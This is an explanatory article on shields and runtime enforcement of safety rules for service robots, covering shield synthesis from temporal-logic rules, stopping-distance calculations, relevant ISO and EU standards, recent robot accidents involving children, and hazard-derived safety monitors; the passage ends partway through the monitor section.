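# Shielding and Runtime Enforcement of Safety Rules in Service Robots

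## What a shield is and where it sits in a service robot

A shield is a component that checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces the action if it would break a safety rule. Shields matter most for service robots, which do useful work for people outside industrial production, such as carrying dishes in restaurants, guiding visitors through clinics, fetching things for older people and tidying rooms. These robots share the floor with people who have no training in robotics and who step out of doorways without warning. Much of the robots' behaviour now comes from learned policies, which are functions from observations to actions that engineers train instead of program. Nobody can check such a function line by line, so the shield checks the actions it outputs and leaves the function unchanged.

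Shields come from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small, automatically built circuit to a design too complex to verify, so that a few critical properties would hold even if the design contained errors. Their running example is a traffic light controller at the junction of a highway and a farm road, where both roads must never have a green light at once. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put the same kind of component around a program that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and therefore makes mistakes as it learns. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, and described the uses of shields in robotics and autonomous driving as first steps.

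Control engineers build much the same thing and usually call it a safety filter. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that researchers in formal methods may reserve "shield" for a controller that a program has computed from logical rules, while roboticists use it for any online filter that intercepts actions.

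### The layers of a robot and the gaps between them

Most service robots are controlled in layers. At the top, a task planner turns a request ("bring the soup to table four") into a sequence of steps. Below it, a navigation policy or an arm policy turns each step into motion, which for a wheeled robot means a path and a stream of velocity commands. At the bottom, motor controllers turn those commands into currents. Nav2, a navigation system for robots that run the common ROS 2 software framework, follows this pattern. Its behaviour tree (a branching script of tasks) calls one module to plan a path and another to follow it, and the system outputs velocities for the motors.

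A shield can sit in either gap. Between the planner and the policy, it handles whole steps, such as "enter the bedroom" or "pick up the knife". *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) works at roughly this level because it covers monitoring and enforcement for ROS 2 actions, which are long-running requests that one part of a robot's software sends to another. It is one of several such tools for ROS.

A shield between the policy and the motors works with speeds and distances. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* is one example. It checks each velocity command against raw sensor data from zones around the robot, then passes the command on, scales it down or sets it to zero. It doesn't use the map or the path planner, so errors in either don't affect its checks. Checking a laser scan with 360 points takes 4 to 5 milliseconds. However, the monitor runs on the robot's ordinary processor, so it has no hard real-time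 safety certification, unlike the safety-rated laser scanners whose technique it copies.

The robotic guide dog in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) has a filter in the same gap. Milo can navigate with a conventional planner or a learned policy. The planner's map misses obstacles in the cameras' blind spots along the robot's sides, while the learned policy may steer close to obstacles to leave more room for the blind person walking beside it. The filter guards against both problems by reading the laser data directly and reducing the forward speed as an obstacle comes nearer, down to zero at a critical distance. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies the main advantage of this design as the ability of a single filter to supervise a classical planner, a learned policy or a human operator without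 changes to any of them.

Where a shield sits in the robot limits which rules it can enforce. A shield at the motor level has information about distances and speeds, but not about whose room the robot is in or what is in the cup. Enforcing a household rule such as "move slowly near the crib" therefore requires additional components. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), a language model translates the rule into a constraint and a perception module finds the crib before a filter can limit the robot's velocity. A rule about which tasks the robot may accept belongs at a higher level. Ramnauth and colleagues describe robots that enforce rules at several levels together, blocking forbidden goals at the top and avoiding collisions at the bottom.

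Speed is another reason to place the shield at a low level of the robot's control system. A large learned policy may need a large fraction of a second to propose its next action, and a person can move in that time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a design in which the policy proposes actions slowly and a faster protection layer checks them. It also warns that two components shown as separate boxes in a diagram may still share a processor, a memory, a power supply or an estimate of where the robot is. A failure in any of these can disable both the policy and its safeguard.

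### Testing, monitoring and enforcement

Engineers first test the robot. Tests and simulations reveal faults, but they show correct behaviour only for the scenarios tested, as *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) notes. Those scenarios may not include a kitchen with an open dishwasher, a wet floor and a toddler.

A runtime monitor checks a robot while it works, rather than in the laboratory, and reports when a rule is broken or about to be. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes runtime monitoring as a lightweight formal method that gives exact information, but only about the executions that actually occur. Runtime enforcement also intervenes so that the rule holds. Nav2 includes one module of each kind. Its Collision Detector reports that something has entered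 a zone, so that another program can, for example, flash a light or sound an alarm, but it does not change the robot's velocity. The Collision Monitor uses the same kind of zones and limits the velocity.

Runtime enforcement predates shields. Bloem and colleagues list earlier methods that halt a program at the first violation, suppress or insert single actions, or buffer actions until they are shown to be harmless. None of these suits a system that must produce an output at every step without knowing what comes next, such as a robot rolling towards a person. The robot cannot delay its next command while the software waits for more evidence, because the wheels keep turning, and even a halt takes time and distance.

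What a shield can enforce also depends on the form of the rule. A safety property states that something bad never happens, so a finite recording, such as a video of a collision, can prove that the robot broke it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for instance that the robot returns to its charger. No finite recording can prove a breach of that rule, because the robot might still return later. A shield should interfere only when necessary, so Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Shield synthesis* that it would put off enforcing a liveness property forever, since there is never a moment when it has to intervene.

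Shields therefore mostly enforce "never" rules. Adding a deadline to a goal helps because it makes the goal a safety property. For example, a recording of the first two minutes is enough to show whether a robot broke the rule "reach the caller within two minutes".

### Rules in linear temporal logic

Before a program can compute with a rule, somebody has to write it without ambiguity. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for computer programs in 1977. An LTL formula describes a sequence of steps. At each step simple statements such as "the robot is moving" are true or false, and a few operators connect the steps: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step", U for "until". Three rules for a household robot might look like this:

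- `G (hot_drink → slow)`. At every step, if the robot is carrying a hot drink, it is moving slowly.
- `G ((moving ∧ X stopped) → (XX stopped ∧ XXX stopped))`. Whenever the robot stops, it stays still for at least three steps, so that a person nearby can get past before it sets off again.
- `G ((occupied ∧ ¬inside) → X ¬inside)`. If somebody is in the bathroom and the robot is outside, the robot is still outside at the next step.

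The stopping rule has the same form as Alshiekh and colleagues' rule that a water tank's valve must not open and close in rapid succession.

The bathroom rule looks clumsy because it forbids only what the robot can avoid. A beginner would probably write `G ¬(occupied ∧ inside)`, meaning the robot and a person are never in the bathroom together. But a person can walk in while the robot is mopping, and the robot can't prevent it. The beginner's rule is therefore not realizable, which means that in some situations the robot has no allowed action.

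By contrast, `G (call → F arrive)`, which means "whenever someone calls, the robot eventually comes", is a liveness property. LTL expresses it as easily as a safety property, which is one reason people expect shields to enforce properties that they cannot enforce.

### How a program computes a shield

In shield synthesis, a program builds the shield from the rule. The program first translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. For the stopping rule, the automaton needs an error state and four ordinary states: moving, still for one step, still for two steps, and still for three or more. It enters the error state if the robot breaks the rule by starting to move after only one or two steps still.

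The automaton tracks the rule but contains nothing about floors, brakes or people. The program therefore also needs a model of the robot and its surroundings. This model is also an automaton, and it describes how far the robot and a person can each move in one step. It can be crude. Alshiekh and colleagues call it an abstraction and require only that it allow everything the real surroundings can do, though it may allow more. It can also omit anything that does not affect safety. For a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues leave out the temperature and even the destination.

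Next, the program forms the product of the two automata. Each state of the product pairs a state of the rule with a state of the model, for example "still for one step, person two cells away". The numbers of states in the two automata multiply, so a crude model helps keep the product small. Even the water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, with one valve and a capacity of 100 litres, gives 602 states.

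The program solves a game on this product between the robot and its surroundings. At each step the robot picks an action, and the surroundings respond with any move the model permits. The program assumes that the surroundings, including any people in the room, always make the worst move for the robot. The robot loses if it reaches an error state. To find the states from which the robot can avoid losing, the program works backwards. It first marks the error states, then marks every state in which, whatever the robot does, the surroundings have a response that leads to a marked state. It repeats the second step until there are no new states to mark. The search takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

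The unmarked states form the safe set, which game theorists call the "winning region". From any of these states, the robot can keep the rule forever, whatever the modelled surroundings do. An action is allowed in a state if it leaves the robot inside the safe set however those surroundings respond.

The water tank example shows how far ahead a shield looks. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and water may flow in at up to two litres a second, possibly with none flowing out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank still has room and no sensor could detect anything wrong. The shield is computed before the system starts to act. At run time it only looks up the current state and compares the proposed action with those allowed.

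### Before the choice or after it

A shield can use its set of allowed actions in two ways. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, hands the policy a list of allowed actions, and the policy picks from the list. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the policy choose freely, passes on an allowed choice and replaces a forbidden one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, whose software computes both kinds, define them in terms of risk, the probability that the rule fails after an action even if the robot behaves as safely as possible from then on. With δ as the highest acceptable risk, the pre-shield is a function from a state to a set of actions:

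σ_pre(s) = { a : risk(s, a) ≤ δ }

The post-shield takes the policy's action a as a second input. It returns a if risk(s, a) ≤ δ, and otherwise returns the action f(s, a), where f is a fallback function that the user supplies. For a rule with no tolerance, δ is zero.

The pre-shield leaves the decision to the policy, which has the information about the task, but many policies cannot accept a list of allowed actions. The post-shield works with a finished policy unchanged, which makes it the natural choice for a robot whose policy somebody else trained. However, the replacement action may serve the task badly. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by having the policy rank several actions, of which the shield executes the first allowed one. They tested this in a simulated grid world of 15 by 9 cells, where a robot had to visit coloured regions without hitting a wall or a second, moving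 agent. Their program computed the shield in 0.6 seconds. Of the shielded learners, only the one that ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it found the best route.

If the shield refuses an action and has no better one to substitute, the robot performs a fallback action, which for a wheeled robot is most often braking to a stop. Könighofer and colleagues point to a second use for the fallback, when something other than the robot's own actions puts it outside the safe set, such as a person appearing from behind a door. The shield then has no allowed action to choose from, so the designer has to specify in advance what the robot does. In this case, Pranger and Könighofer's software permits only the least risky of the remaining actions.

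### What the guarantee covers

Bloem and colleagues set two requirements for a shield, correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that the policy and shield together obey the rules, even where the policy alone would break them. Minimal interference means that the shield changes an action only when necessary, and then as little as possible. Each requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a shield could lock the brakes to ensure correctness or pass every action through unchanged to avoid interfering. Engineers call a shield permissive if it refuses few actions beyond those it must. A shield's practical quality depends largely on permissiveness, because people will soon switch off the shield or loosen its thresholds if the robot keeps stopping for no visible reason.

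For shields computed by the game, Alshiekh and colleagues proved both properties. Minimal interference holds because the shield blocks an action only if, in some world consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action leaves a real chance of a later violation whatever the policy does afterwards. The shield cannot distinguish that world from the actual one, so it has to block the action.

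The argument also depends heavily on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues set up their game so that the robot wins any play in which its surroundings do something the model excludes. This is hard to avoid, because a shield that had to withstand every conceivable event would have no action left to allow. But it means that once a person does something outside the model, the proof no longer covers what follows. Könighofer and colleagues describe another limit, which service robots meet every day. A shield can keep the robot out of every state labeled "collision", but it cannot ensure that the vision system has correctly classified the object in front of it. If the sensors miss a glass door, for example, the shield treats it as an open passage.

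The set of states from which a robot can stay safe depends on where the obstacles are, so a set computed for one room may be wrong for the next, or for the same room after somebody moves the sofa. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* presents an attempt to build this set on the spot. Synthesis software has become fairly convenient, but engineers still have to write the model, as Pranger and Könighofer say of their own tool.

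Adding probabilities can make the model more realistic. Assuming the worst case works well for people, who may well do anything within their top speed. It works poorly for sensors, because a model in which every sensor can fail at every step rules out almost every useful action. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action as long as the risk stays below a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues compared thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 percent in a simulated delivery task with gusts of wind. The 3 and 5 percent shields led to faster learning and higher reward than either the zero-risk shield or no shield. Violations became rarer as the threshold fell.

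With this realism, part of the theory no longer holds. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both keep the overall probability of an accident below a limit and leave every policy that respects the limit unchanged. In a household version of their counterexample, a robot enters one of two rooms at random, with equal odds. Each room has a shortcut that always ends in an accident, and the rule tolerates an accident in half of all runs. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one room obeys the rule, but a policy that takes it in both rooms has an accident every time. When the robot is about to take a shortcut, the shield cannot tell which of the two policies it is following. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with the policy that obeys the rule; if it never blocks, the other policy breaks the rule. This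 problem does not arise with a plain "never" rule.

### A robot and a person in a corridor

As a small example, suppose a robot rolls towards a person down a corridor divided into cells, with time divided into steps. The robot's speed is the number of cells it covers in a step. Its top speed is 3, and it can change speed by at most 1 per step. The person can move up to 1 cell closer per step. The rule is that the gap between them must be at least 1 cell whenever the robot moves, written `G (moving → gap ≥ 1)`.

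In each step, the robot sets its new speed w and moves w cells, while the person moves at most one. In the worst case, a gap of d cells shrinks to d − w − 1.

A robot at speed 1 can stop in the next step, and any gap satisfies the rule once it stands still, so a gap of 1 is enough. At speed 2, the hardest braking brings the robot down to speed 1. During that step the robot covers 1 cell and the person another, so the gap shrinks by 2 and must still be at least 1 afterwards. The smallest safe gap at speed 2 is therefore 3. At speed 3, the robot can only brake to speed 2. The gap shrinks by 2 + 1 = 3 cells and must still be at least 3, the smallest safe gap at speed 2, so the robot needs a gap of 6. In general, the smallest safe gap at speed v is v(v + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the speed, as braking distances do.

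These gaps are enough only if the robot brakes at once. Any other action requires a larger gap. If the robot is at speed 2 and the policy selects speed 3, the robot would cover 3 cells and the person 1. The 6-cell gap required at speed 3 must still remain, so the robot needs a starting gap of 3 + 1 + 6 = 10 cells. The same method gives the gaps for the other cases.

| Current speed | Smallest safe gap | Gap needed to keep this speed | Gap needed to go 1 faster |
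|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | (top speed) |

A synthesis program gets the same numbers by working backward from the unsafe states. It first marks every state in which the robot is moving and the gap is 0. The first backward pass adds speed 2 with gaps of 1 and 2, and speed 3 with gaps of 1 to 3. The second adds speed 3 with gaps of 4 and 5. The third adds nothing, so the unmarked states are the safe set.

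Now suppose the robot is travelling at speed 2 with a gap of 8, and the policy selects speed 3. The shield blocks this. A check that looks only one step ahead would allow it, since the gap afterwards is still 4, but the robot could then no longer brake in time. Slowing to speed 2 in the next step would leave a gap of 1, and in the step after that the robot and person would meet while the robot was still moving. A pre-shield would have offered the policy only speeds 1 and 2, while a post-shield would replace speed 3 with one of them, presumably 2, the closest to 3.

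The guarantee fails if the person jogs. The shield's arithmetic is still correct, but the designer assumed that a person covers only 1 cell per step. Suppose the person covers 2, and the robot is moving at speed 3 with a gap of 6, which is safe according to the table. The robot brakes to 2 and the gap falls to 2. It then brakes to 1, and they collide within that step. A model that included joggers would have required gaps of 1, 4 and 8 at speeds 1, 2 and 3.

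Even with the right person, the rule may permit more than its author intended. A stopped robot may start only if the gap is at least 3 cells, so someone standing 2 cells away can keep it stopped indefinitely without any breach of the rule. The rule applies only while the robot moves, so it also allows a person to walk into a stopped robot. Mitsch and colleagues call this level of protection passive safety, meaning that if a collision happens, the robot was standing still. They point out that a passively safe robot can still stop where others can no longer avoid it, such as at the foot of a staircase while someone is carrying a laundry basket down.

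Their stronger notion, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop as well. Proving it requires a lower bound on how hard the other party can brake and an upper bound on its reaction time. An engineer can look these numbers up for another vehicle, but somebody has to guess them for an older person who leans on a walking frame and has not noticed the robot, or for a guest with a full tray.

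## A restaurant serving robot: stop rules and what they leave out

On the afternoon of 14 November 2026, a boy walking along the aisle of a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea, looked back for a moment and collided with an oncoming serving robot. The hot galbitang (beef short rib soup) it was carrying spilled onto his arm. According to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026), he suffered second-degree burns, was treated twice in the following week and will need hospital check-ups for a year. His guardian says he was neither running nor playing.

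The Korean report *서빙 로봇에 부딪친 아이, 갈비탕에 화상* ("Child who bumped into serving robot scalded by rib soup"; Min, 2026) describes the sequence a little differently. In its version, the robot drew closer while the boy was looking back, and the two collided as he turned to walk on. Both reports rely on the same restaurant footage, which the broadcaster JTBC showed, so neither confirms the other. Neither names the robot's model or states how fast it was going, whether it braked or which safety functions it had, so we can't conclude from them that a particular function failed. But the accident is still a good test of the usual safety rules, because we can ask whether the soup would have spilled on the boy's arm even if they had all worked perfectly.

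### Which standards cover a restaurant robot

The best-known rules for robots near people were written for factories. They are in ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) reports that the standard received its first major revision since 2011 in early 2025. According to The Robot Report, the revision also added the requirements for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, from a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. But the scope of the revised standard's first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes service robots that the public has access to. The American standards for industrial mobile robots don't cover restaurants either. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes the last part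 of that series, which covers daily operation in manufacturing.

The relevant safety standard for a restaurant robot is ISO 13482. The first edition, from 2014, fits only loosely because it covers personal care robots, such as a mobile servant in a home. The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial uses but excludes industrial and medical ones. In June 2026 it was still a final draft awaiting formal approval, so the 2014 edition remained in force. The testing company Intertek already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, which suggests that publication is close or has happened since. For now, a restaurant owner shown a certificate should check which edition it names.

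ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an early working draft of rules common to industrial and service robots, distinguishes service robots, which people of any age or ability may use, from industrial robots, whose workplaces keep the public out or restrict its access. This difference matters when rating safety functions. Under ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), an earlier draft of the second edition, the designer sets the performance required of the control system based on how severe the harm could be, how probable it is and whether the person could avoid it. A small child who is looking backwards cannot step out of the way as a trained worker often can.

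The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, adds requirements for machine learning. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and, as corrected in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. If a safety component or a system built into a machine ensures a safety function through machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must involve an independent assessment body. The Regulation also requires that a self-evolving control system never take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct the machine at any time. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and that data must be kept for a year.

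It is debatable whether the wording covers a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory. Either way, manufacturers have a reason to use a shield. If a learned policy steers the robot and a conventional stop function guarantees safety, the learned part arguably performs no safety function, and the manufacturer avoids the stricter procedure. But if the robot relies on a trained network to detect people and stop for them, that network is part of the safety function.

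### Stopping, slowing down and limiting force

The simplest rule calls for a protective stop. The control system triggers it automatically, for example when a laser scanner detects somebody in a zone ahead, and the robot can resume its task once the zone is clear. In shielding terms, this stop is the fallback action. An emergency stop, by contrast, is triggered by a person pressing a button, and somebody has to reset it afterwards. Machine designers also distinguish between cutting the power at once and braking under control before cutting it. For a robot carrying full soup bowls, this choice can affect whether the soup spills.

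The safety system monitors the robot's speed limit independently of the navigation software. The limit shortens the robot's stopping distance and makes collisions less severe, but it does not depend on where people are.

Speed and separation monitoring is the corridor rule from the previous section, with distance measured in metres instead of cells. When the gap to a person falls below the distance the robot needs to stop in time, the robot slows down or makes a protective stop.

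Some contact is hard to rule out for a robot that weaves between chairs all evening. Power and force limiting allows contact but caps how hard it may be. Designers achieve this with light moving parts, padding, low speeds and limits on motor torque. ISO/TS 15066 lists force and pressure thresholds for different parts of the body, which researchers derived from tests on adults. According to *Robotics* (2024), a description of the draft by DIN, the German standards institute, the new service-robot standard also covers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots.

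### How much room the robot needs

ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the separation distance. In a simplified form, with constant braking, it reads:

S = v_h (t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + v_r² / (2a) + m

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is its reaction time, a is its braking deceleration, and t_b = v_r / a is its braking time. The margin m covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, as well as the reach of an outstretched arm.

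In this example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s, which machine-safety standards commonly assume when the system does not measure the person's speed. The robot drives at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², so braking takes 0.5 seconds. The margins add up to 0.2 m.

- The person covers 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 1.12 m.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 m before the brakes act.
- It covers another 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m while braking.
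- The margins add 0.20 m.

The total is 1.77 m. The person's walking accounts for almost two thirds of it, so good brakes help mainly by shortening the time the person keeps approaching.

The next table gives the distance at other speeds and shows how it varies when one assumption changes. In the third column, the robot brakes at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². In the last column, it brakes at 2 m/s², but the person is a child running at 3 m/s, a speed chosen for illustration.

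| Robot speed | Walking person, braking at 2 m/s² | Walking person, braking at 1 m/s² | Running child, braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| barely moving | 0.52 m | 0.52 m | 0.80 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.79 m | 1.00 m | 1.24 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.08 m | 1.55 m | 1.71 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 1.41 m | 2.15 m | 2.22 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.77 m | 2.82 m | 2.75 m |

A restaurant usually can't keep 1.77 m clear around a machine, though a factory often can. Suppose an aisle between two rows of chairs is 1 m wide and the robot is half a metre wide, about the size of the 444 by 532 mm tray on the serving robot that LG (2023) announced. The robot then passes seated guests at a distance of 25 cm. According to the table, it would need 52 cm even at very low speed, so if the rule counted people at the robot's sides, the robot could never drive down the aisle.

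The designer therefore has to apply the rule only to people ahead, which assumes that seated guests stay seated. A child who slips off a chair 60 cm in front of the robot breaks that assumption. At that distance, the formula permits only about 0.08 m/s, but a robot travelling at 1 m/s needs 45 cm to stop. It would just avoid a child who stood still, but would hit one who took a step towards it.

A guest walking towards the robot causes a different problem. The robot begins to slow when the guest is 1.77 m away and has stopped by the time the guest is half a metre away, as it should. The guest then has to squeeze through a 25 cm gap beside the soup. On a busy evening this would happen on nearly every trip, and the robot would spend much of its time standing in the way. This weakness of stop rules matters even more in crowds.

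### The rules applied to the accident

Suppose the robot in Pocheon had followed the separation rule perfectly. If the boy kept walking while he looked back, as The Korea Daily describes, the robot would have stopped in front of him and he would still have walked into it. That collision would not have broken the rule, which, like passive safety, covers only a moving robot. A collision with a stationary robot is milder, and the bowl might have stayed upright, but the rule doesn't ensure that. The rule works better in the sequence Min describes, where the robot approached a boy who was looking the other way. An early stop would have left him room to turn round and see it.

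All of this assumes that the robot detected the boy. Sensors at one height can miss objects at another. On 28 September 2026, a police patrol robot in the city of Goyang ran into a folding table because it did not recognise the table's lower part as an obstacle, Kim (2026) reports in *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'* ("AI patrol robot rams table, smashing some 20 flower pots").

Force limits miss the hazard of hot spills more clearly. A bump that satisfies every force threshold can still knock over a bowl of soup. Suppose a loaded robot weighing 60 kg bumps into a stationary 20 kg child at 1 m/s. About 7.5 joules are available to deform the two bodies, and force limits exist to keep this part of the collision harmless. If 200 grams of soup at 85 °C then land on the child, the soup gives off roughly 42,000 joules as it cools to skin temperature. Much of that heat goes into clothes and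 air, but even a small fraction burns skin.

The protective stop can itself cause a spill. When a robot brakes, the surface of a liquid it is carrying tilts by a slope equal to the deceleration divided by gravity. At 2 m/s² the slope is about one in five, so in a bowl 16 cm across the soup rises about 1.6 cm at the front rim, and the first surge may reach twice that height. Earlier that April, LG (2023) advertised its serving robot with six independently sprung wheels, which the company says minimise soup spills from sudden stops and starts and from shaking. Gentler braking would also help, but the table shows that at 1 m/s it increases the required distance from 1.77 m to 2.82 m. The separation rule therefore favours hard braking, and its formula does not account for spills.

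Earlier in the year, a robot's own motion injured a child at a show. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach at a Children's Day event in the botanical garden of Urumqi, in western China. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* ("Robot kicked a child during a show"), identifies the robot as a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, which weighs over 30 kg, and writes that it was apparently performing a programmed kung-fu routine when the child entered its range. The organisers said the boy was not seriously hurt and did not need to go to hospital. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, describes the same video of the kick, in which the boy doubles over and falls.

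Separation monitoring addresses this kind of harm directly, since the danger came from a leg moving fast and close to people. But the rule would have to act before the kick, because a humanoid in mid-kick stands on one foot and may fall if its motors halt. The shield should therefore block the kick unless the area within reach is clear, with enough margin for anyone who walks in during the movement. A rope in front of the audience would have given much the same protection. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology.

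### Rules for the load

The rule "soup never spills on anyone" is not realizable, because a guest can always knock over a bowl. To protect guests from hot soup, an engineer has to write rules for the robot's speed, its acceleration and when it sets off.

Tying speed to the load is the most obvious candidate, and it fits the form `G (hot_liquid → slow)` from the previous section. By the arithmetic above, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² instead of 2 needs the same 1.77 m if it drives at about 0.6 m/s. On a 15-metre trip it arrives 10 seconds later, but the soup tilts half as far when it brakes. That short delay seems worth accepting when the robot is carrying something that can scald a child.

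It is harder to determine whether the tray holds hot liquid. Some serving robots can weigh their load. KED Global reported in 2023 on a Bear Robotics model whose four-level tray adjusts its height to the weight of the food. But weight is a poor guide to danger, because a stack of cold plates may weigh more than a bowl of soup. The restaurant's ordering system is a better source. LG describes a serving-robot service that already connects to table ordering and call bells, and such a link could in principle mark a delivery as hot when someone orders a soup such as galbitang. Staff could also press a button, or an infrared sensor could check the tray. Where the information is missing, the shield should assume that the load is hot, which slows cold deliveries but ensures that the rule is still applied to hot ones.

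Larger margins near children can also be enforced, but with more difficulty. At 1 m/s, the robot needs a margin of 2.75 m for the running child in the table, instead of 1.77 m. At half that speed the distance is 1.71 m, so a robot that halves its speed whenever a child may be near can keep roughly its normal margin. To apply the rule only when it is needed, the robot has to tell children from adults, which is difficult because a seated adult and a standing child are about the same height. If it mistakes an adult for a child, it slows down unnecessarily, but if it mistakes a child for an adult, the child loses the extra protection. A restaurant can avoid the need for a classifier by marking areas on the robot's map, such as the surroundings of a play corner, and enforcing the lower speed there for everybody.

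None of these rules covers a person who walks into a robot that has already stopped. The useful measures there are mostly physical. According to The Korea Daily, the boy's guardian asked for covers or guards against spills and for hot dishes to go on the lower part of the robot. A tight lid works whether or not the sensors detect the child, whether the robot is moving or stopped, and whether the robot hits the child or the child hits the robot. A low shelf shortens the soup's fall and keeps it away from most people's arms and faces, though a shelf at an adult's knee may be at a toddler's chest. The trays on LG's robot are adjustable in height and number, so at least that model could carry soup lower without being replaced.

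For nearly every hazard, ISO's 2024 draft lists measures under the same three headings, in this order: inherently safe design, safeguards, and information for use. Lids and low shelves belong to the first group and a shield to the second. A shield can also catch lapses in using the design measures. Staff in a hurry will leave the lid off or put the soup on the top shelf, and a robot with a sensor on each tray could stay in the kitchen until somebody corrects the mistake. The rule for lids is `G ((hot_liquid ∧ ¬covered) → ¬moving)`. It is easy to enforce while the robot stands at the counter. If a lid falls off on the way, however, obeying the rule would take an instant stop, which is impossible, so the rule would have to allow for braking time.

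At present much of this work falls to the staff. In *Safety Precautions*, from the manual for its Servi Plus robot, Bear Robotics tells users to take care with hot dishes when loading the tray, to watch the robot at peak times and stop it by hand if a collision seems likely, and to leave the preset speed alone because changing it can cause collisions. It also tells them not to turn the sound off completely, since people who can't hear the robot may walk into it. Nothing indicates that the robot in Pocheon was a Servi Plus.

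Several of these instructions could become runtime rules. The software could lock the maximum speed and prevent the robot from driving with the sound muted. It could also check the weight on each tray against the permitted load before departure. The instruction to watch for collisions at peak times, however, makes a waiter the last safeguard when waiters are busiest. The manual also warns people not to get in the robot's path while it is moving. Staff can learn this in a few minutes, but guests, some of whom are too young to read, never see the manual.

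## A mobile robot with an arm: deriving a rule monitor from hazards

The rules for hot soup in a restaurant follow from one accident and some arithmetic. A robot that also has an arm can hurt people in many more ways, such as hitting someone with the gripper, dropping what it is holding or driving through a doorway with the arm sticking out. Its designers need a systematic way to find the rules before accidents happen. LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, developed one called the Safety Monitoring Framework. The main paper, *SMOF* (2018), describes how to generate the rules from a hazard analysis using formal verification.

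The case study uses KUKA's omniRob, a mobile platform with a lightweight arm. This industrial robot carries boxes of parts between shelves and workstations in a factory, where the people working near it can receive training. But a household robot with wheels and an arm would have most of the same hazards.

The Toulouse researchers call the component that enforces the rules a safety monitor. It intervenes as a shield does, but it checks the robot's state instead of each proposed action. It has its own sensors, computer and means of intervening, so that a fault in the main software cannot disable it.

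### From hazards to invariants

The hazard analysis, HAZOP-UML, begins with diagrams of the robot's tasks. One diagram might list, in order, the messages that a user and the robot exchange during a handover. The analyst combines every element of the diagrams with guide words such as "no", "later" and "other than", and asks what would happen if it went wrong in that way. For example, combining "robot presents the gripper to the user" with "later" gives a case in which the user has stopped paying attention and may collide with the gripper. In *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016) report 100 deviations like this with some degree of harm. From these they derived 13 safety invariants, which are conditions that must hold at all times.

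The technique is simple to learn, but the guide words only prompt questions. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), the method's main limitation is that recognising hazards in the answers takes expertise.

Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, reports that the monitor could handle 7 of the 13 invariants. A monitor can handle a hazard only if it can detect the danger early enough and prevent it. Other measures have to cover the remaining hazards. Masson's second case is the French company Sterela's robot for measuring runway lights at night. Operating rules for staff address five of its ten most critical hazards, mechanical design addresses one, and the monitor addresses four.

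### A warning region before the limit

One of the KUKA invariants is that the arm must not extend beyond the base while the base moves at a speed of V0 or more. The robot avoids collisions by measuring the distance from its base to obstacles, so an arm that reaches beyond the base could hit someone while the measured distance still looks safe. In LTL, the rule is `G (folded ∨ speed < V0)`.

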